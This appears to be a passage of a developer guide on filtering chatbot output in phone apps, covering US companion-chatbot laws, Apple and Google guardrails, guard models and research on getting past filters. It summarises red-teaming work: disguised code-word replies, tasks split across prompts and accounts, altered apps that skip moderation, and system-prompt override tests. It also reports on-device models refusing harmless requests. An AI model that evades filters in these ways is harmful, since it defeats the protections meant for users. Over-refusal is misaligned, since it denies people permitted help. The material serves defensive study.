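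Developers whose apps use the iPhone's built-in model also agree to follow Apple's acceptable use requirements for the model and to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of them. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces this clause from Apple's developer agreement. The clause doesn't define "reasonable" or list the forbidden uses, so a team should check its policy against the separate requirements before release.

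### Laws on chatbot output

In the United States, the laws most directly relevant to chatbot apps cover *companion chatbots*, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted 12 states with such laws in September 2026. Those in California, New York and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require the app to disclose that it is an AI, and to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. Several also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals.

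California's current law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. For users they know are minors, operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law exempts bots used only for customer service and some bots in video games. But it may cover a general assistant because, as Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law*, the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, not how the company markets it.

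Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, replaces the rules for minors with a much longer list. From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children will have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, disordered eating, drinking or drug use. The list also covers simulated romantic interest, excessive flattery, claims to be conscious, and advice to hide use of the app from parents (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026). An operator must either determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone. The old rules for minors appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before the new list takes effect, so a team would be wise to keep following them in the meantime.

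Under Adam's Law, a chatbot generally must not try to diagnose or treat a child, even with a disclaimer. A reply could therefore pass the MLCommons benchmark even though the operator must take measures to prevent it. The law does allow age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, which a filter that blocks whole topics might wrongly remove.

New York's new law takes effect sooner, on 1 January 2027, and defines chatbots more broadly. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers generative systems that give "ongoing, adaptive responses" in natural language, but exempts some narrow tools. It lists 12 unsafe features that an operator may offer only to users it has determined, by an approved method, are not minors. These include sexual content, the promotion of self-harm, flattery, personal opinions, and outputs suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions or a professional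 relationship with the user. A tutoring app could violate the last restriction by calling itself the pupil's teacher.

Some of these rules will be hard to turn into labels for reviewers. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, quotes the policy analyst Justine Gluck, who asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A filter also can't enforce every rule by checking the reply alone. New York restricts the use of personal information that the user gave more than 12 hours earlier, and the reply doesn't show when the user gave it. Switching off long-term memory would enforce that rule more reliably.

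### The same question in three apps

If a user asks what happens when you mix bleach with another cleaning product, a chemistry tutoring app for older pupils, a children's companion app and a general assistant should answer differently, even though the hazard is the same.

| App | What the policy allows | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry tutor | Explaining that bleach gives off toxic gas with acids or ammonia, with the chemistry at textbook level | Quantities, equipment or conditions for producing the gas |
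| Children's companion | Telling the child never to mix cleaning products and to ask an adult; if someone already has, to get into fresh air and tell an adult at once | Details of the reaction, or any suggestion to try it or keep it secret |
| General assistant | Naming the products to keep apart, describing the symptoms of exposure, and advising the user to leave the room and call a poison centre | Any plan for making the gas on purpose |

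The tutor and the assistant can name the dangerous combinations because this is common knowledge that a person cleaning a bathroom needs. The companion leaves them out because a young child might try one, and a warning against mixing any cleaning products protects the child just as well. If the companion's reply began "I'm worried about you", it would suggest that the chatbot has feelings, and New York's law will forbid chatbots to suggest this to minors from January.

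If the user then asks how to fill a room with the gas, all three apps should refuse, whatever reason the user gives. If the user said earlier in the conversation that they wanted to die, the assistant's list of products to keep apart could help them do it, so the policy forbids the list and requires a referral to a crisis service. A reviewer who saw only the final question and reply would label the list harmless.

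## Why the output is checked, and where the check must sit

The main argument for checking what the model writes is that harmful output can vary less than the requests for it. The home-security app's policy forbids a timed plan for getting into a particular neighbour's house. Someone who wants one can present the request as a chapter of a novel or as a job for a security tester, write it in a rare language, or spread it over a dozen messages. A filter on requests has to recognise all of these disguises and any new ones. The plan itself can vary less, because a burglar can't use it unless it gives the times and the way in.

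An output check also covers cases where the request contains nothing to detect. The user who got a bagel recipe with nuts in it and the volunteer who wanted a login page for the chess club both made innocent requests. When a planted instruction hijacks a mail assistant, the user's own words are harmless too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) argues for checking the model's responses wherever the danger came from, because only the model's side of the exchange can carry out the harm.

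### Evidence from paired filters

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe classifiers that the AI company Anthropic built to filter harmful content for its Claude models, one for requests and another for replies. They tested both on jailbreaks whose disguises were missing from the training data. The request classifiers did worse on these than on familiar jailbreaks, but the reply classifiers did better.

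The paper's appendix offers two explanations. The first is that the disguises were new only to the request classifier, since a new way of asking doesn't necessarily produce an unfamiliar kind of answer. That makes the result a poor test of unfamiliar replies, but it does support checking output. The second, which the researchers offer as a hypothesis, is that the unfamiliar jailbreaks more often damaged the model's ability to write a sensible reply, and the damaged replies looked suspicious. If this is right, the advantage would shrink against a jailbreak that didn't degrade the reply.

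In a separate comparison, they replayed a sample of the hired attackers' prompts. With safety training alone, 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the request classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the reply classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The reply classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that had got past the other defences, which is a good reason to use both classifiers. The comparison can't show which classifier is better, because it has no figure for the reply classifier alone.

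### How harmful replies get past an output filter

Attackers can disguise both their request and the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) found that attackers had got past Anthropic's earlier reply classifier by having the model answer in code words or metaphors. Some of these replies made no sense without the request that set up the code.

Disguise, however, makes a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it answered with 74% accuracy. Under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply, accuracy fell to 32% and 49%. The researchers were worried by the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less. A small on-device model would probably lose more accuracy, since the weakest models in the earlier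 jailbreak tests could not read a disguised request.

Splitting a task is harder to counter because each reply is harmless by itself. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, wrote 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that a weak, unrestricted model usually got wrong and a well-guarded model usually refused. In their attack, the weak model breaks each question into innocent-looking parts, puts them to the well-guarded model and combines the answers. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1% of the questions when asked directly and 45% when the weak model split them up. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%. Some correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but guessing can't explain most of the rise.

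Brown and colleagues also cite the real case of a man who set off a car bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A filter that blocked every such reply would also block answers to hunters and people planning a party.

Other replies are complete and undisguised, and only the circumstances make them harmful, as with the list of cleaning products for a suicidal user or the one-time passcode sent to a stranger.

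### Theoretical limits

Two groups of researchers have tried to prove that filters must fail. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) treats a filter as a function that passes permitted text unchanged and replaces forbidden text with something permitted, such as a refusal. The paper covers filters that judge what a text means, rather than ones that look for listed words.

Their first result applies to code. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have it or none does. Secretly copying messages to another phone is such a behaviour, so no filter can classify every program correctly. The theorem assumes unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but they point out that antivirus software has struggled with much the same problem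 for decades. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that is right about most programs, or one that blocks any program it can't analyse.

The second result covers ordinary text of limited length, and it needs three assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user specifies, such as a cipher.
- The filter doesn't know which transformations the user can reverse.
- A transformed version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can turn it back.

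Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. Take any permitted text *y* and any forbidden text *x*. Some reversible transformation *g* turns *x* into *y*. The filter can't tell from *y* whether the model composed *x* and then applied *g*, so under the third assumption it must forbid *y* too. Since *y* could be any permitted text, a consistent filter must permit everything or nothing.

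The proof is valid, but its first assumption is a strong one. "A worn latch is worth replacing" could in principle stand for a complete burglary plan. But if the code simply pairs that sentence with the plan, the user must already have the plan to specify the code, and learns nothing from the reply. A general cipher avoids this problem, but it usually produces gibberish, which there is no reason to display in a home-security app. Models also make mistakes when applying complicated transformations, although Glukhov and colleagues expect tools that run code to solve this problem. They concede that the result does not hold for a filter that reads the request together with the reply.

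Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their results on cryptography, in particular on *time-lock puzzles*. These are locked messages that anyone can create quickly but that take a fixed, long time to open. The standard design uses the function

*f(n, r)* = *r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known method is to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and using more computers doesn't speed it up. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a short cut.

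Their main theorem is that a model can exist for which every request filter much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. What looks like an ordinary request hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The model must be built to look for such puzzles, solve them and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may seem contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 a thief stole more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum through a kind of flaw that people had regarded as theoretical.

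They also prove a theorem about filtering replies, which holds even if the filter can run for longer than the model. For any harmless model, they construct a second model whose replies are harmful but which no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies. The result depends on how they define "harmful". An imaginary judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, decides whether a reply is harmful by solving a puzzle hidden in it. This represents harm that appears only when somebody acts on the reply. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly steering the company away from certain kinds of client.

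But a burglar has to understand a burglary plan, so a filter with the same information could detect the harm too. Ball and colleagues say output filters are trivial to construct where harm is easy to judge. Their theorem is therefore most relevant to advice with remote consequences and code with subtle flaws, and much less relevant to insults or directions for an assault.

The proofs in both papers support the claim that no filter outside a model can be guaranteed to work for every possible model and every possible kind of harm. This is narrower than the papers' conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. Neither paper estimates how often a filter would fail in a real app, so a team still has to measure that.

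### Checking the request, the conversation and the account

The simplest way to catch a reply in code is to give the filter the request as well. Cunningham and colleagues replaced their request classifier with one that reads the request and then the reply as the model writes it. Hired attackers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier pair of classifiers. That is about half the rate, but the old rate would have produced only about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The new system also used a larger model to check replies, which may account for part of the gain. The approach still makes sense and matches the MLCommons guidance for human reviewers. A filter that reads the request will also read any lies in it, so it should block the plan even if the user claims to own the house.

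The filter must check the whole conversation to catch split tasks. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, some with split tasks and some with planted instructions, and tested 17 monitoring set-ups on them. They scored how well each set-up separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on planted instructions. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored only 0.52 on planted instructions.

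However, the monitors often raised alarms at the wrong time. In one transcript, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 would correctly identify the attack but come too late to stop it, and one at message 1 would interrupt work that was still harmless. Pramod and colleagues therefore counted an alarm only if it came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. By that measure, every monitor did poorly on split tasks. A language model wrote the agent's side of these transcripts and simulated the tool results, so real conversations may be easier or harder to monitor.

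When the check runs also matters in designs that watch for a gradual drift towards harm. *THRD* (2026), a proposed defence against jailbreaks that build up over a conversation, evaluates each reply only after the user has received it, and uses the result to decide how to treat the next message. The justification is that one slightly helpful reply seldom completes a harmful task. This is reasonable for slow attacks, but if a single reply contained a complete burglary plan, an app that relied on this check alone would catch it only after displaying it.

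A user can also start a new conversation for each part of a task. Brown and colleagues recommend recording each account's requests and replies and judging them together, an approach they found promising. A user could evade this by opening more accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) proposes a monitor that gathers related requests from different accounts as they arrive and judges them as a group.

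Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* why this may not be enough. Three accounts might each ask for one harmless function. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who plans to combine the functions into malicious software. The requests can be identical in both cases, and the service can't see whether anyone combines the answers afterwards.

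Researchers tested ten policies on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. A usable policy could wrongly block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every policy, including one adapted from the cross-account design, either exceeded those limits or failed to stop the attacks. The test favours the attacker, who hides among many honest users requesting exactly the same functions and splits every task perfectly, which few people who misuse a phone app will do.

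Sun and colleagues suggest remedies outside the filter, such as reliable identity checks, rate limits and a cost for opening new accounts. All make an app less private or less convenient. A team might reserve them for features such as code writing, where a split task could do serious damage, and let people use the bedtime stories without signing in.

### Five ways to connect an app to a model

A good filter is useless if the attacker can go round it. Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Scout*, studied how Android apps connect to language models and whether the developers' restrictions hold up against someone who can watch the phone's network traffic and alter the app. Any owner of an Android phone with enough skill can do both. They describe five architectures, which differ in where a developer could put a check:

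| Architecture | Where the developer can check the output |
|---|---|
| The app contacts a model company's server directly | Only inside the app |
| The app contacts the developer's server, which uses the developer's own model | On the developer's server |
| The app contacts the developer's server, which uses a model company's model | On the developer's server |
| As above, but the model's output goes to another server, which carries out an operation such as a flight search | Before the operation, and again before the result goes to the phone |
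| The model company's server requests the operation itself and passes on the result | Where the request for the operation arrives, and again before the result goes to the phone |

In the last two, the model's output can trigger an action before any text reaches the screen, so a check on the final reply would come too late to stop a fraudulent booking.

The researchers examined 181 apps by hand and got round at least one restriction in 127 of them. These are the counts that bear on filtering:

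| Restriction | Apps that had it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any moderation of harmful content | 120 | 98 |
| A separate moderation model | 8 | 4 |
| A limit on the length of the request | 68 | 63 |
| Hiding part of the reply | 6 | 6 |

All 120 apps relied on the refusals built into the language model, and the researchers usually defeated these with well-known jailbreaks, so most of the 98 failures had nothing to do with where a check ran. Moving such an app's traffic through the developer's server would change little unless the server also ran a separate filter.

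Only eight apps used a separate moderation model, and all eight used it to check the user's request, not the reply. In four of them, the app itself sent the request for moderation and decided from the verdict whether to send it to the language model. An altered app could skip moderation and send the request straight to the language model, however good the moderation model was.

The length limit failed in the 63 apps that enforced it only in the on-screen text box, and it held in the five where the server also checked the length. The six apps that hid part of a reply did so to sell the rest as a paid feature, not for safety. All six had already sent the whole reply to the phone, where the researchers could read it in the network traffic. A safety filter that only hid harmful text on the screen would fail in the same way.

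These are counts of apps that could be defeated at least once, not attack success rates. The researchers skipped 11 apps that detected tampering and 12 that required payment, so they probably missed some of the better-protected ones. They could also observe servers only from outside, so they may have missed checks there. A later automated scan of 2,950 apps nevertheless obtained unrestricted use of the model in 120, and well-known jailbreaks then worked in 46.

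Ibrahim and colleagues blame poor tools and documentation more than carelessness. Some model companies offered no software library for Android, so developers copied examples meant for servers, where storing a secret access key in the code is much safer. One keyboard library's sample code put the key in the app, and all 22 scanned keyboard apps that used the library were open to misuse. Some developers dismissed the researchers' warnings, and one replied only after an attack had cost the company money. Developers made at least 16 apps more secure.

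### The rule for cloud models

With a cloud model, the phone should receive only text that has passed the filter. The app sends the user's message to the developer's server. The server identifies the account, adds the system prompt, calls the model, runs the filter on the request and reply together, and returns either the reply or a refusal. The access key stays on the server, and nothing the app sends can switch the filter off. If the model's output triggers an action, such as sending an email, the server checks the action before carrying it out.

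A proxy that another company runs may not let a developer add an output filter. Google's Firebase proxy keeps the access key off the phone, but one developer who used a Firebase service told Ibrahim and colleagues that they could not change how it behaved. A developer in that position has to rely on the model provider's filter or run their own server between the app and the model.

Streaming makes the rule harder to follow, because the server has to hold back each piece of text until the filter checks it. When Sharma and colleagues simulated streaming, their system stopped the reply too late in about 1% of jailbreak attempts. In an earlier trial, a programming error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first looked like a classifier failure. Testers should therefore read the text the phone receives, because the screen may not show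 all of it.

### When the model and the filter are both on the phone

An app that runs its own model on the phone can't follow this rule, because the phone's owner controls the model, the filter and the code that connects them, and with enough skill can remove the filter. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend techniques that detect altered apps, such as Google's Play Integrity service, but warn against relying on them alone. Sending each reply to a server for checking wouldn't solve the problem either, because an altered app could skip the check, as it could in the four apps above. It would also sacrifice privacy and offline use, the main reasons for running a model on the phone.

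A filter on the phone is still worth having because most of the people it protects do not want to remove it. The owner of a phone whose mail assistant has read a planted instruction, the person with a nut allergy, and the parents of a child using the companion app all want it to work. The filter also blocks answers to people who type a harmful request out of curiosity or anger but would never take an app apart. This matters for small models, some of which answer plainly harmful questions without any jailbreak.

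How much the app helps the skilled attacker who remains can be measured as *uplift*. Brown and colleagues define this as the share of harmful tasks that someone can complete with a guarded model, minus the share they could complete anyway with a weak, unrestricted one. If an app contains a small open model that anyone can download, its uplift is close to zero, since a person able to remove the filter could run the same model on a laptop. Uplift is greater if the developer has given the model specialised knowledge, for instance by training it on a locksmith's manuals, so such material is safer on a server.

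The built-in models on iPhones and Android phones are a partial exception. Their filters are part of the operating system, so changing the app isn't enough to remove them.

Developers can also limit the app's model to replies approved in advance, an option Glukhov and colleagues discuss. This would ruin a general assistant but might suit a medicine-reminder app that needs only a few dozen sentences. An attacker could still replace the app's code, but would gain nothing from the approved sentences.

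Some harmful output hurts no one until it leaves the phone, and it may leave through a service the developer controls. If a pupil gets the bedtime-story app to mock a classmate and shares the story through the app's own service, the server can check it even if the pupil has tampered with the filter on the phone. But the developer can no longer stop the story if the pupil copies it into another messaging app.

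## The filters built into iOS, Android and cloud model services

Apps that use the phone's built-in model or a large company's cloud model get some filtering without any work by the developer, but apps that ship their own open model generally get none. Platform filters target harms that almost every developer would forbid, such as encouragement of self-harm, so they cover only part of a policy like the home-security app's.

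### Apple's checks on the prompt and the reply

iPhone apps reach the built-in model through a software library called the Foundation Models framework. Apple calls its filters *guardrails* and applies them twice. The first check covers the model's input, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's prompt and any tool calls (requests by the model for the app to run a function, such as a search). The second check covers the reply. Apple intends it to block harmful replies even when someone has crafted the prompt to get past the first check.

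Apple said in June 2026 that it uses separate guardrail models for different languages and that native speakers help test its models by attacking them. An Apple engineer wrote in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that the phone's language and region setting influences the guardrails. A team that releases its app in Spanish and Korean therefore can't rely on tests in English.

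If either check finds a problem, the app receives a guardrailViolation error instead of the reply. The error doesn't specify the kind of harm, which can stop a safety feature from working. In *Improved Guardrails Error Handling*, a developer of one sec, an app that helps people spend less time on social media, described such a case. The app asks the model whether the user appears to be in deep distress, so that it can show details of crisis services, but the guardrails often block the exchange and the app never gets an answer. Apple said it was investigating. An app covered by the companion chatbot laws would need another way to detect suicidal thoughts, such as its own check on the user's message.

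The error can also have a technical cause. The developer who started the thread *Error with guardrailViolation and underlyingErrors* asked the model to extract the time from "Go to gym at 7PM", and the request failed, apparently because a safety file was missing from the device. Blocking is the safer response when a check can't run, but it means these errors can't be used to count harmful replies.

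### Blocks and refusals

The model can also refuse a request itself, as a result of its safety training. In the thread *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, an Apple engineer explained that an app can catch such a refusal as an error only when it uses *guided generation*, a feature that lets the developer define the fields a reply must fill, such as a title and a list of ingredients. In plain text, a refusal arrives as an ordinary reply, and software can't always tell it from an answer, so a news app might display "I cannot fulfil this request" as the summary of an article.

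The developer in that thread had told the model to explain its refusals, and it gave reasons such as bias in the article. The engineer warned against treating these reasons as accurate error messages, because the model generates them the same way as any other text. They may offer clues, but they aren't reliable enough to justify rewriting a system prompt.

### The permissive setting

Apple offers a permissive setting for apps that have to process upsetting text, such as news about a murder. The engineer in the first thread described it as a way to turn the guardrails off, but added that it suits only some uses and that the model may still refuse. According to *Context management model safety*, a chapter of a programming textbook, the setting usually produces a written refusal where the default would produce an error.

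The permissive setting works only for plain text. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the developer of a snooker app found that the guardrails in a test version of iOS 27 blocked questions about the player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. The setting fixed this for plain text but not for guided generation, which the app needed to fill in its player cards.

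| Setting | Form of the reply | Apple's guardrails | If the model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Plain text | On | The app gets what looks like an ordinary reply |
| Default | Guided generation | On | The app gets an error |
| Permissive | Plain text | Off | The app gets what looks like an ordinary reply |
| Permissive | Guided generation | On | The app gets an error |

A developer can therefore turn the guardrails off only where refusals are hard to detect. Turning them off is also riskiest for some of the apps that would benefit from it most. A mail assistant, for example, summarises whatever strangers send, including planted instructions, and with the guardrails off no platform filter checks the summary. A developer who turns them off should add a replacement output filter.

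### Changes in iOS 27

iOS 27 has a rebuilt on-device model, so tests on iOS 26 may no longer be a good guide. Apple says that it adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false alarms and improved them again in iOS 27, but it gives no figures. One developer in *Plenty of LanguageModelSession.GenerationError.refusal errors after 26.4 update* reported that refusals rose from almost none to about 30% of requests after the first of these updates. Both accounts could be true, since Apple was describing the filter and the developer was describing the model's own refusals.

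The thread *Foundation Models* contains a similar report about a health app that summarises users' own glucose readings. The app had worked on iOS 26, but on the second test version of iOS 27 the model refused every prompt, even with the permissive setting. Apple may have fixed this before the public release, but the case still shows that a system update can change an app's output even if the app's code hasn't changed.

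The refusals in the health app were a different type of error, LanguageModelError, which also covers problems such as rate limits and overlong conversations. An app that handles only guardrailViolation would not catch them.

The framework now accepts other models, which is the largest change for filtering. Apple's own cloud model also has guardrails. A developer in the first forum thread reported that these guardrails blocked some harmless requests to analyse songs, and that identical requests passed only some of the time.

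Apple's session *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) explains how a model company can write a package that connects its model to the framework. The package translates the conversation for the model, returns the reply and raises an error if the model refuses. The session doesn't mention guardrails, so developers can't assume that Apple's filters check these replies. The same caution applies to open models that the framework runs on the device. Changing models can take a single line of code, and a developer who does it to get better answers could lose the output filter without noticing.

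### Gemini Nano's three layers

On Android, AICore, the system service that runs Gemini Nano, provides the filtering. Zhang and Couque (2024), in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano*, describe three layers of protection:

- *Safety training.* Google trains all Gemini models, including Nano, to take safety into account.
- *Safety-aware fine-tuning.* To adapt Nano to a particular task, Google trains a LoRA block, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside the original model. Where applicable, the training data includes safety examples relevant to the task.
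- *Filters on input and output.* AICore checks the prompt and the result against Google's safety filters before the app receives anything.

As of December 2026, Google still promises "a thorough evaluation against our safety filters" in its documentation. Zhang and Couque say the filters work "without any loss in quality", but they give no measurements, and the claim would be true only of a filter with no false alarms.

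The second layer may do little for apps that write their own prompts. ML Kit, Google's library of ready-made AI features for apps, includes functions with fixed tasks, such as summarising and proofreading, so Google can choose suitable safety examples for each one. ML Kit's Prompt API instead lets an app send almost any request directly to the model. Google can't know in advance whether the app will write bedtime stories or answer questions about medicines, so these apps probably depend mainly on the first and third layers.

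Apple lets developers do this kind of fine-tuning themselves. In its developer agreement, Apple (2025) defines an adapter as an add-on that fine-tunes the built-in model for a purpose that Apple's acceptable use requirements permit. Law Insider's copy of the agreement requires developers to keep adapters compatible with the current model. Because fine-tuning could weaken the model's refusals, a developer should repeat the app's safety tests after training an adapter or updating it for a new model.

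AICore handles each request separately and keeps no record of prompts or replies, so it can't detect repeated attempts at the same forbidden request. But it limits how many requests each app can make in a short period and, for some apps, over a day. Google presents these limits as quotas, not as a safety measure, but they should slow an automated attack that depends on hundreds of attempts.

### Whether anyone moderates the Prompt API

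Google's account of AICore seems to conflict with a warning from Capawesome, which makes tools for app developers. Capawesome's *Capacitor ML Kit GenAI Prompt Plugin*, which documents an unofficial add-on that connects apps to the Prompt API, warns that the output is "not moderated" and that developers are responsible for reviewing it. ML Kit's terms also make developers solely responsible for the safety of their apps, although such terms assign responsibility for problems without showing whether a filter exists.

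AICore's filters probably do run, because the Prompt API is built on AICore. Capawesome's warning probably means that nobody checks whether the output suits a particular app. Capawesome isn't affiliated with Google, so its wording is weak evidence that the filters are absent. It is still sensible for developers to plan as if the warning were literally true, because Google's filters would block few of the replies that only one app's policy forbids, such as a companion app telling a child that it has feelings.

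According to the plugin's documentation, the Prompt API has so far been validated only for English and Korean, so its behaviour in other languages is less certain. It also doesn't run on phones with an unlocked bootloader. The bootloader is the start-up program that normally prevents the owner from replacing the operating system, so this restriction makes it harder to remove AICore's filters by installing an altered version of Android.

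### Adjustable settings in cloud services

Cloud services usually give developers more control. Google's *Understand and use safety settings*, a guide for apps that reach Gemini through Firebase, explains how to choose a threshold for each category of harm, such as harassment. In May 2025, the default setting blocked content with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. Defaults can change when Google releases a new model, so setting every category explicitly is safer than relying on them.

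These thresholds are based on how likely a reply is to be unsafe, not how harmful it would be. The filter could pass a reply with a low probability of containing a method for making a chemical weapon, yet block a mild insult that it classifies with confidence. A team that has ranked its hazards by severity can partly correct for this by setting stricter thresholds for the categories with the worst outputs. Anything in the policy that Google's categories don't cover needs a separate check.

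The guide's iPhone example sets the thresholds in the app's code. Someone who can alter the app could presumably loosen them, so it is safer to call the model from the developer's server and keep the thresholds there.

Google's cloud service also reports whether it blocked the prompt or the reply. According to Google's *Process blocked responses*, which covers the business version of the service, a blocked prompt returns a reason and no reply. When the filter blocks a reply, the response contains an empty reply and a code for the reason. An app that checks only for text would treat the two cases alike. A safety team should record them separately, because a blocked reply means that the crafted input got past the model's safety training and the model wrote something the filter classified as harmful.

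Some companies, including OpenAI, also offer a *moderation endpoint*, a separate service that scores text for different kinds of harm. Developers can use it to check any model's output and can choose a threshold for each category. But it works as an output filter only if the developer sends it the model's replies, and doing that with an on-device model would make the app less private and require an internet connection.

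If an Android app falls back to a cloud model on some phones, the cloud settings apply to replies on those phones and AICore's filters check replies on the others. Google's overview of Gemini Nano describes no adjustable thresholds, so a developer who makes the cloud settings stricter shouldn't expect the on-device replies to change.

### Outside tests of Apple's filters

None of these documents from Apple and Google gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The most detailed outside evidence comes from *A First Look* (2025), in which the security firm CyCraft tested Apple's on-device model and its guardrails together. CyCraft ran the tests on a laptop in June 2025, using the first test version of macOS 26.

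The firm made 196 attempts to override rules in the system prompt. Apple's system blocked 70.4% of them, so about 58 succeeded. Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano each blocked 69.5%, or about two fewer attempts than Apple's system, and Llama-3.2-3B blocked 55.1%.

Apple's system did much better against jailbreaks. CyCraft tried 2,280 of them and had another model score each result from 0 (a successful attack) to 1 (a refusal or a harmless reply). Apple's system averaged 99.5%, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4.1-nano and 92.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. The guardrails stopped most of the attacks before any reply appeared.

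The gap between the two results is probably due to what the guardrails detect. A content filter can recognise the dangerous request in a jailbreak, but someone trying to override the developer's rules may request something harmless, like the history essay from the diary app. In that case, only the model's training to follow instructions can prevent the override.

The jailbreak score also doesn't measure false alarms. CyCraft gave full marks whenever the guardrails blocked an attempt and reported no tests with harmless requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Over-blocking was a problem at the time. For example, one developer found that a later test version refused to name the capital of France.

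CyCraft then tried Apple's advice to write important instructions in capital letters. The system blocked 76.0% of the 196 override attempts, about 11 more than before. CyCraft calls this a significant gain, but a difference of that size could be partly luck. The wording of the rules may also have changed slightly, because another model rewrote them to add the capitals. Still, capitals are easy to add, so a developer might as well use them.

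In a final test, a second model repeatedly reworded 50 harmful requests in response to replies from Apple's model. Most failed, but 13 ended with technical detail that CyCraft thought an attacker could use, and another five were doubtful. The successful versions resembled academic or professional work, much like the false claims of purpose in the Cisco Talos logs. CyCraft judged the replies by reading them and didn't consider the 13 overtly harmful, so another reviewer might count fewer.

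Apple compares safety layers to slices of Swiss cheese, in which a problem gets through only where the holes line up. If a model's training and a filter would each stop 90% of attacks on their own, 1% get through when the two fail independently, but 10% get through when the same attacks defeat both. CyCraft's rewording got past both the model's training and the guardrails, which suggests that their weaknesses overlap.

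In 2026, RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, reported in *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* that its researchers had got past Apple's filters in 76 of 100 trials, and that Apple had hardened them in iOS 26.4. Both studies predate the rebuilt model in iOS 27, so their percentages don't measure how well the current system works.

### What the developer still has to add

CyCraft lists self-harm, violence and adult sexual material among the content that Apple's guardrails flag. A policy might also forbid many outputs that don't resemble any of these, such as insecure code, a dangerous dose of medicine or a passcode sent to a stranger.

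Apple treats the guardrails as the bottom layer and expects developers to add three more. The first is safety instructions in the system prompt, such as one telling the diary app to respond kindly to bad news. Apple trains its model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's prompt, but admits that this isn't "bulletproof", and CyCraft's override test supports that. Developers should never put text from users or outside sources in the instructions, because the model would then give an attacker's words the same priority.

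The next layer limits what users can send. The app can place the user's words inside the developer's own prompt, or offer a fixed list of prompts. With a fixed list, a user can't type a jailbreak. This could work for the bedtime-story app, where a child could pick an animal and a setting, but not for a general assistant, which has to accept open-ended requests. It also wouldn't stop an instruction planted in an email that the app summarises.

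The last layer covers risks specific to the app. For the bagel recipes, Apple suggests an allergy warning or a setting for dietary restrictions. For a trivia game that should avoid controversial subjects, it suggests extra instructions or a list of blocked keywords. It recommends that developers with machine-learning experience train a classifier, which is more robust.

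## Running a guard model on the app's replies

The classifier that Apple suggests training would be a *guard model*, a separate model trained to judge whether a request or a reply is harmful. A blocked-word list can't distinguish the home-security app's advice about a worn latch from a plan to force one, since both use the same words. A guard model considers the whole text. Developers can download a guard, pay for one as a cloud service, or train one on their own policy. The main difficulty is that the guard has to run on every reply, and on a phone it uses memory and battery that the app's model also needs.

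### How a guard turns a reply into a score

Many of the smallest guards are *encoders*, models that read text but don't write any. Suppose a user asks the home-security app how burglars get in, and the app's model answers. An encoder guard then works as follows:

1. The software joins the request and the reply into one text and splits it into tokens.
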